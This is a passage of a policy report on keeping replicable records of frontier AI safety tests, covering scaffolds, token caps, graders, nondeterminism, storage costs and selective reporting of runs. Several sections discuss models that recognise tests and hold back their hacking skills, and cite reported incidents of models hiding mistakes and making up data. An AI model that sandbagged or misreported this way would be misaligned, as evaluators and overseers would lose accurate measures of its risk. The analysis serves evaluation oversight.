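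In a trial with human volunteers, a developer might compare how well beginners plan a laboratory task with and without the model's help. The same volunteers can't take part again, because they have already learned the task. A re-run with new volunteers counts as replication in the National Academies' sense, but it may take months and produce a different result simply because people have become better at using AI. Recomputation takes far less work, though privacy rules may restrict who can see the volunteers' data.

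The last case is a task on the live internet, where pages change and someone may have posted the answers since the original test. Developers can avoid this by giving the model a fixed copy of part of the web. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Anthropic did so in one evaluation, with an index of about 100,000 documents. But a fixed copy tests something narrower, since the model can't sign up for a service or deal with a site that behaves unexpectedly. A developer that used the live web could comply by recording exactly what access the model had, but a re-run would follow the same procedure under different conditions, and its score might mean little.

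The table assumes that the developer has kept good records, including the transcripts.

| | Recomputation | Reconstruction | Re-run | Independent confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn model | Yes | Yes | Only if the developer kept the model | Only if the developer kept the model |
| Vanished grader | Yes, from the stored grades | Yes | Partly, with a substitute grader | Yes |
| Free-form probing by experts | Only if the experts gave scores | Yes | Loosely, with comparable experts | Yes |
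| Trial with human volunteers | Yes | Yes | Yes, with new volunteers | Yes |
| Task on the live internet | Yes | Yes, if the transcripts include the pages the model saw | Same procedure, changed conditions | Yes |

Recomputation and reconstruction are possible in nearly every row, but the re-run, which the clause was written for, is the most likely to be impossible. A drafter who wants the records to be useful years later should therefore expressly require developers to keep transcripts and scores, rather than rely on a court to read that duty into the word "replicate".

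### A repeatable test can still be a bad one

If a re-run roughly matches the original score, the developer probably did not invent that score, and the file was probably fairly complete. Re-runs can also expose some cherry-picking. If the developer ran the same test several times and published the lowest score, re-runs will tend to score higher. But a re-run won't reveal that the developer tried two scaffolds and published only the weaker one's score, because a faithful re-run will use the weaker scaffold and get about the same score.

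A matching re-run is much weaker evidence that the test measured what it was meant to measure. The National Academies illustrate the difference with an archery target where three arrows have landed close together but far from the centre. Similarly, a grader that rejects a correct flag because of a stray space will reject it in every re-run, and the telltale label in OpenAI's protein test would have appeared in every faithful re-run.

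Models that recognise tests cause a more serious problem. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report's conclusion that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Suppose a model holds back its hacking skills whenever it detects a test. It might solve about five of the 40 tasks both for the developer and for every outsider who repeats the test, and each matching result would make the low score look more trustworthy than it is.

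Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that reproducibility is the standard way to find and correct distortions in measurement. That is fair for a faulty grader, because an outsider preparing a re-run has to read the grading code and may spot the mistake. It is less convincing for a model that recognises tests, because a faithful re-run preserves the cues the model picked up on. To detect the problem, the outsider would have to deliberately change the procedure, for example by replacing an obviously artificial company name in the simulated network with a realistic one and checking whether the score rises. A good file makes that experiment much easier, because the outsider can change one thing and keep the rest the same. A different test might also help, though the model could recognise that one too.

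## What the record of a test must contain

A developer should record anything about a test that could change the decision based on it. In the 40-task example, each task is worth 2.5 percentage points, and one more success would have triggered stronger safeguards. Research from 2025 and 2026 shows that several settings can change a score by more than 2.5 points. Most of these measurements come from programming tests, which outsiders can run freely, so they are better evidence of which settings matter than of how much each would change a hacking score.

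### The model and its safeguards

The record should identify the exact snapshot of the model, ideally with a checksum, which is a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. A product name is not enough because it can cover more than one variant. SecureBio, for example, received two variants of GPT-6.2 Astra.

The record should also list the safeguards that were active, because outsiders can't assume that safeguards lower a score. McCaslin and colleagues mention an OpenAI system card in which the model with safeguards outscored the version without them on two chemical and biological tests, possibly because training the latter never to refuse had damaged its abilities.

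Outside testers usually reach a model over the internet, through a company that hosts it, and the connection can affect the result. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of AI models, describes such problems in *Why benchmarking is hard*. It found that one host never received the setting for how hard an open OpenAI model should reason, so the model scored the same at all three levels. Other hosts cut answers short. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on one test between its own interface and a widely used standard one.

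### Prompt, scaffold and sampling settings

The record should include the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before the task, since it is only a few lines of text. Its wording now matters little on simple tests. Epoch AI tried several prompts and sampling settings on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, and got average scores between 74% and 80%, a spread that chance could explain. But Epoch warns that the prompt can matter much more when the model has to use tools.

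The scaffold has a larger effect. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, changing the scaffold alone moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. The developer needs to keep the scaffold's code, because a phrase like "standard agent with command-line access" could describe hundreds of different programs.

Sampling settings control how the software picks each word the model writes. The best known is temperature, which sets how much chance enters the choice. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested a small programming model called DeepSWE-preview at two temperatures. It solved 31.4% of tasks at the temperature its makers recommend and 20.4% at a temperature of zero. Another model, Devstral-2, did about equally well at both temperatures tested, so nobody can tell in advance whether the setting will matter.

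The record should cover failed elicitation attempts as well as the setup behind the published score. An outsider will trust a low score less if the record shows that staff spent two hours on prompts and never tried extra training than if it shows two months of work. Whether each of those trial runs needs its own complete record depends on how the duty defines a test.

### Attempts and token budget

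Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and testers usually cap how many a model can use on each task. For hacking tests, this cap may be the most important number to record. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of its tasks only after the cap was raised from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures hacking tasks by how long a skilled person would need to complete them, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million increased that length from roughly two hours to 14. A developer that wanted a reassuring result could get one by setting a low cap, and a reader who didn't know the cap couldn't tell.

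More tokens don't always help. AISI found that, on a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that a larger budget barely changed one model's score on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges. But its experiments capped tokens at 2.5 and 5 million, well below the range in which AISI saw its late successes.

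The record must also define precisely what counts as an attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), which reports AISI research on programming, mathematics and medicine, gives a good example of a full description. Every task was run five times under each condition. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but an AI judge ended the run if three in a row were essentially the same. In one condition the software told the model whether each answer was correct, and in the other it only confirmed that the answer had been saved. When the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary. A system card might describe all of this as "five attempts", and an outsider who allowed only one answer per attempt would then be running a much harder test.

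### Tasks, machines and exclusions

Test tasks often contain mistakes. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. After they fixed the defects, scores rose by up to 12 points across 19 combinations of model and scaffold. The ranking hardly changed, so the defects matter little to someone choosing between products, but they could matter to a developer whose safeguards depend on whether a score passes 15%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in another programming test, SWE-bench Pro, are broken, many because the checking program rejects correct solutions. The developer therefore has to keep the task files as they were when the test was run, because a later, corrected version may produce different scores.

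The machine on which the model works also affects the result. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment on Terminal-Bench with six levels of memory and processing power. The same Claude model scored 6 points higher with no limits than with strict ones. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the increase mostly prevented crashes. Beyond that, it let the model use methods that had been impossible, such as installing large software packages. Anthropic recommends recording both the resources guaranteed to each task and the resource level at which the system shuts the task down.

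Exclusions are easy to overlook, but they can change a decision. OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models because it had trouble running them, according to Epoch AI. Suppose that seven of the 35 failures in the 40-task example were crashes. If the developer drops them, the success rate becomes five out of 33, or 15.2%. That is above the 15% limit, even though the model has still solved only five tasks and 15% of the original 40 is six. The record has to show which attempts crashed, what the developer did about them, and whether it had set its limit as a count or a percentage.

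### The grader

If a program checks the answers, the developer can keep its code. An AI grader requires a fuller record that includes its exact version, its instructions, its own sampling settings and the rule for combining several grades. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which AI graders recognised answers from their own model family and scored them more generously. For human graders, the record should include their qualifications, their instructions and how often they disagreed.

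The form of the answer belongs here as well. OpenAI tested o3 on questions about problems in virology experiments and asked it to pick a single correct option. It scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which designed the test, later asked both models to find every correct option. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, report that o3 then scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier format had probably hidden real progress in a dangerous subject. (The question sets also differed slightly, so the format may not explain the whole change.)

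### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

Even with every setting fixed, a re-run may produce different text. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same prompt should give the same answer every time.

Running the same model on the same prompt with the same settings often doesn't produce the same answer, because computers round numbers, and rounding makes the order of additions matter. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it returns 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch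 affects the order in which the chips add numbers. One user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

The differences are tiny and usually harmless, but sometimes two tokens are nearly tied, and a tiny difference can change which one the model picks and so the text that follows. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. Thinking Machines Lab sent one open model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

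When a model uses tools, a one-word difference in its output can change the command it runs and lead to a different result. Bjarnason and colleagues ran 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature ten times each on 500 programming tasks. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation.

Testers sometimes record a random seed, a number that makes the software's random choices repeatable. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed isn't enough for replication because it doesn't affect rounding or batches.

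Engineers can remove the variation if they accept slower computing. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results. All 1,000 answers then matched, but in a separate speed test a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. The lab also showed that the variation rarely comes from parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, which Yuan and colleagues had partly blamed. Yuan and colleagues got a similar improvement from more precise arithmetic, which cut the standard deviation of a model's scores on one mathematics test across 12 hardware setups from about 9 points to zero. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that making large models exactly repeatable is an engineering problem with no fundamental obstacle.

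A record-keeping law shouldn't require that rerunning a test produce identical text. The extra computing would cost far more than storing the original outputs, and a procedure can be replicable even if the text varies. The developer should instead record the type and number of chips, the numerical precision and the version of the software that ran the model. An outsider who gets a different score can then check whether differences in these explain it.

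### Transcripts and the final figure

Because nobody can count on generating the same transcripts again, the developer should keep the originals, including those of attempts that crashed.

The record needs a separate entry for how the score was calculated, because the same transcripts can yield very different scores. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran DeepSWE-preview in its original scaffold, it solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% of them at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times.

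Testers usually estimate the chance that a model succeeds at least once in *k* attempts as 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*), where *m* is the number of attempts made at a task, *c* is the number that succeeded, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. According to *CT0* (2026), which presents an AI model for cybersecurity, OpenAI's cards for its GPT-5 series report this figure for *k* = 12, based on 16 attempts at each hacking task. If a model solves a task once in 16 attempts, its average success rate is 6.25%, but the formula gives 75%. The higher figure is defensible in a safety test, since an attacker can also keep trying, and *CT0* accepts it as an upper bound. But a reader who mistook it for an average would greatly overestimate the model's success rate.

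Developers also change how they calculate scores from one release to the next. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* reports that Anthropic switched between averaging five and ten trials on GPQA, and that OpenAI cut the number of answers it used for majority voting on a mathematics test from 64 to eight between o1 and o3.

### STREAM and how system cards measure up

The STREAM checklist is the most detailed public standard for describing such tests. Its full form has 28 criteria under six headings: the threat the test addresses, how the test was built and graded, elicitation, the model's results, a baseline such as human performance, and how the developer interpreted the findings.

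The three lead authors each expanded an earlier checklist by one of their co-authors, then merged their drafts. They took comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people then used a nearly final version to score two recent system cards, and the authors clarified the wording after seeing the results.

Each criterion has a minimum version worth half a point and a fuller version worth one point. For elicitation, the minimum is a brief account of the prompts, tools, scaffold and sampling strategy. Full marks also require the limits on tokens or time, the temperature and more detail on the prompts. A developer can withhold dangerous details without losing marks if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and that body confirms this in the card.

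McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM for published reports, so it is a good list of topics for a stored record but sets too low a standard of detail for each. A reader can judge a test from a short description of the scaffold and one sample question, but an outsider needs the scaffold's code and all the questions to run the test again. STREAM version 1 also doesn't fully cover free-form probing or trials with human volunteers. *EvalCards* (2025) proposes a similar published summary for AI models in general, which would include the prompts and the form of the input.

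Reed and colleagues, who had all helped write STREAM, applied it to three system cards from spring 2025. They chose the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed available. Two of the researchers independently scored most of the tests, and the group invited the companies to object.

The table shows how many of the applicable criteria each card met at least partly.

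| System card | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory procedures | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude 4 | Its best-documented test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-documented test | 5 of 19 |

No card gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or the results that would have proved the developer's conclusion wrong. The missing elicitation details matter most for replication. But the three companies wrote their cards before STREAM existed, and the figures are now more than a year old. The figures also cover only what the companies published, and a developer could keep complete records but publish only a brief summary.

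There is less systematic evidence on hacking tests. *CT0* says that the frontier developers' published Cybench scores, which it sought for comparison with its own model's, "cannot be reproduced as stated" because the developers' cards leave out the token budget, scaffold and sampling settings. The Sandbox Bench passage in OpenAI's Astra card has similar omissions.

### What existing tools log

Software for running tests can produce much of this record automatically. Inspect, AISI's free tool, saves a log that includes the model's messages, tool calls and scores. McFadyen and colleagues used it for their study, and Epoch AI uses it for its tests.

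These tools can only log what passes through them. An outside tester's log will contain the model name they requested, but they can't see which snapshot the company's server used, what chips it ran on or how large the batches were. Staff also have to record the reasons for their decisions, such as why they dropped a task or chose a limit of six. Even careful testers leave gaps in what they publish. Epoch describes its public task definitions as "extremely close" to the code it ran, and says it plans to link each run to the exact version in future.

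Public leaderboards, which rank models on a shared test, have similar gaps. Terminal-Bench lists recommended memory and processing power for each task. When Anthropic ran the test, its scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks failed because of faults in its system. Anthropic had shut tasks down as soon as they exceeded the recommended amounts, while the leaderboard's host let tasks exceed them briefly. Both had followed the published figures, which came with no rule for how strictly to apply them.

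### Has anyone re-run a published safety test?

No outsider, human or AI agent, seems to have publicly re-run a frontier developer's published safety test faithfully from the developer's own description, though somebody may have done so privately. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that OpenAI's policy leaves it to the company's own safety group to request such a re-run.

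SecureBio's later test of o3 in virology comes closest, but SecureBio changed the answer format. A faithful re-run would probably have given about 59% for both o3 and o1 again, and would not have shown the improvement.

Outsiders have re-run tests of general ability much more often than safety tests. Epoch AI compared the GPQA scores developers reported for models released between 2023 and 2025 with its own results, and found that most matched closely. This suggests that developers rarely inflate scores on that test, but it isn't strong evidence about safety tests. GPQA is one of the easiest tests to repeat because it is public, involves no scaffold and has one correct answer per question.

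### A complete record for the 40-task test

The details below are invented, like the test itself.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Snapshot 14, with checksum; identical to the released model |
| Safeguards | Outer filters off; trained refusals still active; no refusals in the test |
| System prompt | Full text |
| Tasks and environment | 40 task folders and disk images; 16 GB of memory guaranteed and 48 GB allowed; no internet access |
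| Scaffold | Code for version 3.2; command line and Python; summary of earlier steps after 130,000 tokens |
| Sampling and hardware | Temperature 1.0; random seeds; chip type and number; numerical precision; software version |
| Attempts and budget | One per task; up to 50 million tokens and two hours, with the clock stopped during installation; unlimited flag submissions |
| Elicitation | Three prompts tried on ten practice tasks; 60 staff hours; no extra training |
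| Grader | Code for the flag checker, which ignores spaces; notes from a staff review of all 35 failures |
| Exclusions | None; three crashed attempts restarted |
| Transcripts | 43, including the three that crashed |
| Calculation | 5 ÷ 40 = 12.5%; limit of six successes, set two weeks before the first run |

The transcripts take up little space. A token is about four characters of English, or four bytes. If every attempt used all 50 million tokens, each transcript would contain at most 200 megabytes of text, and all 43 would contain at most 8.6 gigabytes. Doubling that for timestamps and formatting gives about 17 gigabytes. The true figure would be far smaller, because a scaffold usually resends the earlier text to the model at every step, and each repeat counts towards the token budget. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 transcripts totalling 25.58 billion tokens, or about 426,000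 each. At that length, all 43 would fit in 150 megabytes, even after the same doubling.

The disk images, which hold the simulated computers the model attacks, add 200 gigabytes, assuming 5 gigabytes each. Code, prompts and scores take up negligible space, so the whole file comes to about 220 gigabytes.

Cloud storage at an assumed two cents per gigabyte per month would cost $4.40 a month. The replication clause would have required eight years of storage for a model on sale for three years, which would cost about $420. A backup would double that cost. By comparison, AISI paid about $10 on average for each attempt with a 50-million-token limit, so running the 40 tasks once would cost around $400.

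### Is the duty too burdensome?

The cost of storage is therefore a weak objection, because the companies concerned could afford even an enormous archive. Storing the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched for break-ins would cost roughly $400,000 a year on the same assumptions, if their average length matched that of the transcripts in Bjarnason and colleagues' collection. That is less than 0.1% of $500 million, the revenue above which New York's heaviest duties apply.

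Staff time costs more than storage. Suppose an engineer spends three days completing and checking the file for each test, at $1,000 a day. For a model with 50 safety tests, that comes to $150,000, plus about $21,000 for storage. The total is small for a frontier model developer, but engineers would do this work in the last weeks before a release, when they have the least time. Logging tools would help, and so would writing the file during the test, as anticipated in the original clause.

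Some costs are harder to estimate. Biology tests can contain dangerous material, which needs secure storage for years. Trials with volunteers involve personal data, and some test environments include commercial software that the developer may not have the right to copy and keep. Detailed files also give opponents more to use in a lawsuit, which is probably a stronger reason for companies to resist the duty than the cost of data storage.

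The objection would be stronger if the law covered every trial run of every unfinished model, because three days of paperwork for each would be excessive. A sensible rule would require the full record for tests used to support a decision and an automatic log for the rest.

### Keeping the model itself

The replication clause did not cover the model's weights. Nobody can re-run a test without them, so a new law could reasonably add them.

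Storing model weights is cheap. A model with two trillion parameters, at two bytes each, would occupy 4 terabytes and cost about $80 a month to store on the assumptions above, or $7,700 over eight years. Using an old model is harder, because somebody has to maintain software and chips that can run it. A thief could also steal any stored copy, although a developer can keep a retired model offline.

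In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of future models it uses heavily in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment is valuable, but it was not designed for checking safety tests. Developers often test unfinished snapshots or versions trained not to refuse, which the commitment doesn't necessarily cover. It also gives outsiders no right to run the old models, and it depends on the company's survival.

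A law could require developers to keep the weights of any version whose test result they relied on, for as long as they keep the test record. If the tested and released versions differed only in an outer filter, one copy of the weights would be enough for both. The developer would also need to keep any AI grader it owns, or the graded transcripts if another company owns the grader.

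## Which test runs the duty covers

The sample record for the 40-task test would let an outsider repeat the published run exactly, but it would not show whether there was a second run, such as the one that scored eight. A record therefore needs to be complete as well as detailed, meaning that it includes every relevant run, published or not. The replication clause clearly required detail, but whether it required completeness depends on the words that define which tests a developer had to record.

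### "Used in any assessment"

The New York State Senate text that the governor signed covers tests and results "used in any assessment of the frontier model" if the act or the developer's own safety protocol required the assessment. The earlier A print lacked this condition, which excludes tests unrelated to safety. Because the developer writes the protocol, the condition also gives it some control over which tests the duty covers.

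The California Legislature's wording covers only tests used in "the assessment" of whether the model could cause critical harm. Suppose a developer assessed a model in August and again in September with different tests. New York's wording would cover both assessments if the protocol required both. Under California's, the developer could argue that only the September assessment counted, because it relied on that one for the release.

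"Used" is harder to interpret. On a narrow reading, a developer uses a result only if it relies on that result for its conclusion. On a broad reading, it uses every result the assessors looked at, including those they rejected. The narrow reading would let a developer escape the duty by ignoring any bad result, which can't be what the legislature wanted. But the legislature could have written "conducted" or "considered", and a court might hesitate to read "used" so broadly when the penalty was up to $10 million.

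On a sensible middle reading, a developer uses a result if it affects either the conclusion or the choice of which results to rely on. A developer that compares scores of five and eight and publishes the five has used both, because both affected its choice of which to publish.

The signed act also kept the A print's ban on knowingly misleading omissions, which covered documents "produced pursuant to this section". The test record is arguably one of those documents. If so, leaving the other run out of the record could itself break the law. A developer would reply that "produced" means published or handed over, and that the test record was neither.

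### Checkpoints, pilots, crashes and abandoned tests

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. Developers test checkpoints partly to see whether training is going well, and these copies are usually weaker than the deployed model, which is a good reason to leave them out. But a developer short of time might rely on a late checkpoint's score instead of testing the final version, and the clause would then cover that test because the developer used its result. Otherwise, the clause probably doesn't cover checkpoint tests unless the protocol requires them at set points in training. The records could therefore miss a possible sign that the model has learned to hold back, such as a late checkpoint solving eight tasks when the final model solves five.

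Staff run pilots to find faults in a test, such as a grader that rejects correct flags. If a pilot runs the final model on the real 40 tasks and produces a score, it is effectively a full run, and the developer should have to record it. The argument for exempting other pilots is that they assess the test rather than the model. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system that writes personalised content, made this distinction clearly by treating all pilot data as diagnostic and fixing the formal dataset and scoring rules before the real experiment.

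The clause very likely required developers to list crashed runs, with the reason for each. A developer could argue that a crashed run has no result to record, but the rule for handling crashes is part of the testing procedure, since dropping crashed attempts can push a score over the limit. The outsider also needs to know that staff didn't discard runs because of how the model was doing. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) excluded runs only on technical signs of failure, such as exhausted credit or a dead sandbox.

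Suppose staff try a stronger scaffold, see eight successes and go back to the weaker one. They could argue that the duty doesn't cover the stronger run because few attackers would have such a good scaffold and they never used the result. New York's signed act supports a good answer, because it required the protocol to describe in detail how the developer would test whether someone could make the model more dangerous by giving it more computing power or combining it with other software. A scaffold is other software, so a run with a stronger one looks like part of a required assessment. The case for covering the run is weaker in California, where the protocol had to address such modifications but the replication clause covered only the assessment of the model itself.

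Outside testers' results fall under the clause if the developer cites them in its assessment, because the wording doesn't depend on who ran the test. In practice, the tester may own the tasks and refuse to hand over the transcripts, so the developer may have nothing detailed to keep. The developer could solve this by requiring the tester, in their contract, to keep a full record for the same period. The duty should also cover an unwelcome report that the developer reads before release and dismisses, since the developer chose to rely on other results.

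Abandoned tests are the hardest case. Suppose staff stop after 15 tasks because the model has already solved five, then switch to a different test. On the middle reading, the clause should cover the abandoned test, because staff saw its early results and acted on them, so it shaped the assessment. The developer could argue that an unfinished test has no result, and stopping can be right, as when OpenAI retired the protein test with the telltale label. Covering abandoned tests would also be difficult to enforce, because someone who dislikes a test's results can usually find a technical fault in the test, and an outsider will struggle to prove whether the dislike or the discovery of the fault came first.

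### How much selection can change a result

A developer that leaves out runs can gain a lot by repeating a test. Suppose the model's true success rate is 20%. On average it will solve eight of the 40 tasks, above the limit of six, so the developer should add the stronger safeguards. The chance that it solves exactly *k* tasks is C(40, *k*) × 0.2^*k* × 0.8^(40 − *k*).

| Tasks solved | Chance |
|---|---|
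| 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.13% |
| 2 | 0.65% |
| 3 | 2.05% |
| 4 | 4.75% |
| 5 | 8.54% |
| Fewer than six | 16.13% |

An honest developer that runs the test once therefore has about a one-in-six chance of wrongly releasing the model with ordinary safeguards.

With five independent runs, the chance that every run scores six or more is 0.8387^5, or 41.5%. A developer that publishes only its lowest score therefore has a 58.5% chance of reporting a score below six and avoiding the safeguards.

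The same five runs would be very useful if the developer reported all of them. Together they contain 200 attempts, and the model has only about a 3% chance of solving fewer than 15% of them.

These figures assume independent runs, which in practice means drawing 40 new tasks each time. Runs on the same tasks tend to give similar scores, because some tasks are easy for the model and others are beyond it. *AgentLens* (2026), which presents a test of coding agents, describes five identical runs of one model on 32 items. The model passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16.

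*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) divides the variation in scores into data variance, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction variance, which comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. A developer that repeats a test on fixed tasks can exploit only the prediction variance.

Suppose a large pool contains 10% of tasks that the model always solves, 20% that it solves half the time and 70% that it never solves. The model's average score is 20%, and in a single run on 40 tasks drawn at random, it has a 16.1% chance of solving fewer than six. If the developer runs the same 40 tasks five times, the chance that at least one run falls below six is about 35%, compared with 58.5% for five independent runs. If the model either always or never solved each task, all five runs would give the same score and the chance would stay at 16.1%.

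Real tests seem to behave like the example with the 35% chance. In one of the setups that Bjarnason and colleagues ran ten times, DeepSWE-preview's scores averaged 31.4%. If every task had been equally hard, the standard deviation of those scores would have been about 2.1 points. It was 1.0, about half that, and the invented pool gives a similar ratio.

Correlation offers little protection if the developer changes the test between runs. With a weaker scaffold that halves the true success rate to 10%, a single run would have a 79% chance of scoring below six.

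### Private testing on a public leaderboard

The best evidence that AI companies test many versions and publish selectively concerns performance rankings, not safety tests. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its data covered about two million comparisons and 243 models from 42 providers, from January 2024 to April 2025.

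Arena let companies test unreleased variants under anonymous names and published scores only for models the companies made public. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's vision leaderboard. Meta also listed a special version of Llama 4. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes a statement from Arena that Meta should have made clear it had customised that model to appeal to human voters.

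Singh and colleagues tested the advantage by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The 17-point gap between the identical copies is weaker evidence than it appears, because each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. The size of the advantage is also uncertain. The paper gives the simulated gain as about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. The researchers disclose that several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

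Arena replied that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of scores, and that any provider could test privately under a policy Arena had published in March 2024. It estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink to nothing as new votes arrived. That last point is good, because new votes will correct a score that was high only by luck in private testing. But as Willison complained, Arena's first replies on social media didn't address the fact that companies could leave the other variants' scores unpublished.

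Arena has since changed some of its rules. It marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted after the release. Its 30 April policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires companies that want an early listing to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Nobody can pause or end the test of a public model once it starts, which would be a good rule for safety tests too. However, a later version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets companies test several variants, withdraw them and receive the results privately. Arena has not adopted Singh and colleagues' main recommendation to publish every score permanently.

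### Selective reporting of safety results

No public case seems to show a frontier developer running the same safety test several times and publishing only the most favourable result. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that developers' safety reports may omit results that are difficult to disclose, and *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) accepts that developers have an incentive to disclose selectively. Both papers argue from incentives and don't count actual cases.

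The nearest cases involve test results that companies did not publish. New Mexico's attorney general, who is suing Meta over child safety, obtained the company's internal chatbot tests through the lawsuit. According to *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots*, a June 2025 report gave failure rates of 66.8% for child sexual exploitation, 63.6% for a category covering sex crimes, violent crimes and hate, and 54.8% for suicide and self-harm. These figures became public only because Meta had kept the records and the lawsuit led to their disclosure. But the tests concerned a consumer product's content rules, and there is no sign that Meta published better figures from the same testing.

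*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports an allegation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. In May, OpenAI committed to giving each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control, but its system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers. OpenAI is confident that it complied with the law, and it published assessments under a separate framework. Even if the allegation is correct, failing to publish a promised assessment is different from choosing which results of an assessment to publish.

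Companies also publish results that embarrass them. Two days after that article, OpenAI disclosed six safety incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The incidents involved models hiding mistakes and making up data, according to Constantin (2026, *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*). OpenAI also explained how it would report later incidents. This counts in OpenAI's favour, though outsiders can't tell whether there were other incidents. Outsiders also almost never see unpublished runs, so the lack of documented cherry-picking is weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

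### Logs, test plans, run numbers and counts

A legislature that wanted complete records could choose among four remedies.

| Remedy | What it catches | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Log of every run | Extra, crashed and abandoned runs | Run the test outside the logging software |
| Registered test plan | Tasks, scaffolds or limits chosen after seeing results; planned tests that never appear | Run the test secretly first, or register a vague plan |
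| Sequential run numbers | Deleted or withheld runs, which leave a gap | Start a second series, or assign numbers only after seeing results |
| Published count of runs | One score chosen from several | Label full runs as pilots, or count several runs as one |

A full log is feasible, at least for a small project. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), an audit of how evaluation choices affect rankings, logged 147 amendments to its plan, kept every negative result and recorded four faulty launches that were halted. A frontier developer has many more people running tests, so its software would need to create each entry automatically at launch.

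A secret run would be hard to spot in the developer's accounts, because repeating the 40-task test would cost only about $400. An auditor would do better to compare the log with the servers' count of requests to the unreleased model.

Even with a complete log, a developer can decide afterwards that six successes were never alarming. Registration addresses this problem. For full marks on this point, the STREAM checklist by McCaslin and colleagues requires a developer to state what results would have changed its conclusion, and whether it registered that interpretation publicly or with a credible third party. Reed and colleagues suggest a looser version, in which developers publicly register an indicative set of results that would signal a substantial increase in risk. That seems wise, since developers often weigh several tests together and can't reduce the decision to one number.

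*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that registration is more necessary when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because cost no longer discourages researchers from trying again until they like the result. The paper is responding to the objection that registering such experiments is pointless. To deal with people who experiment first and register later, it proposes that researchers disclose how many prompts and models they tried in pilots. This helps more with careless researchers than with dishonest ones, who can leave out pilots as easily as runs.

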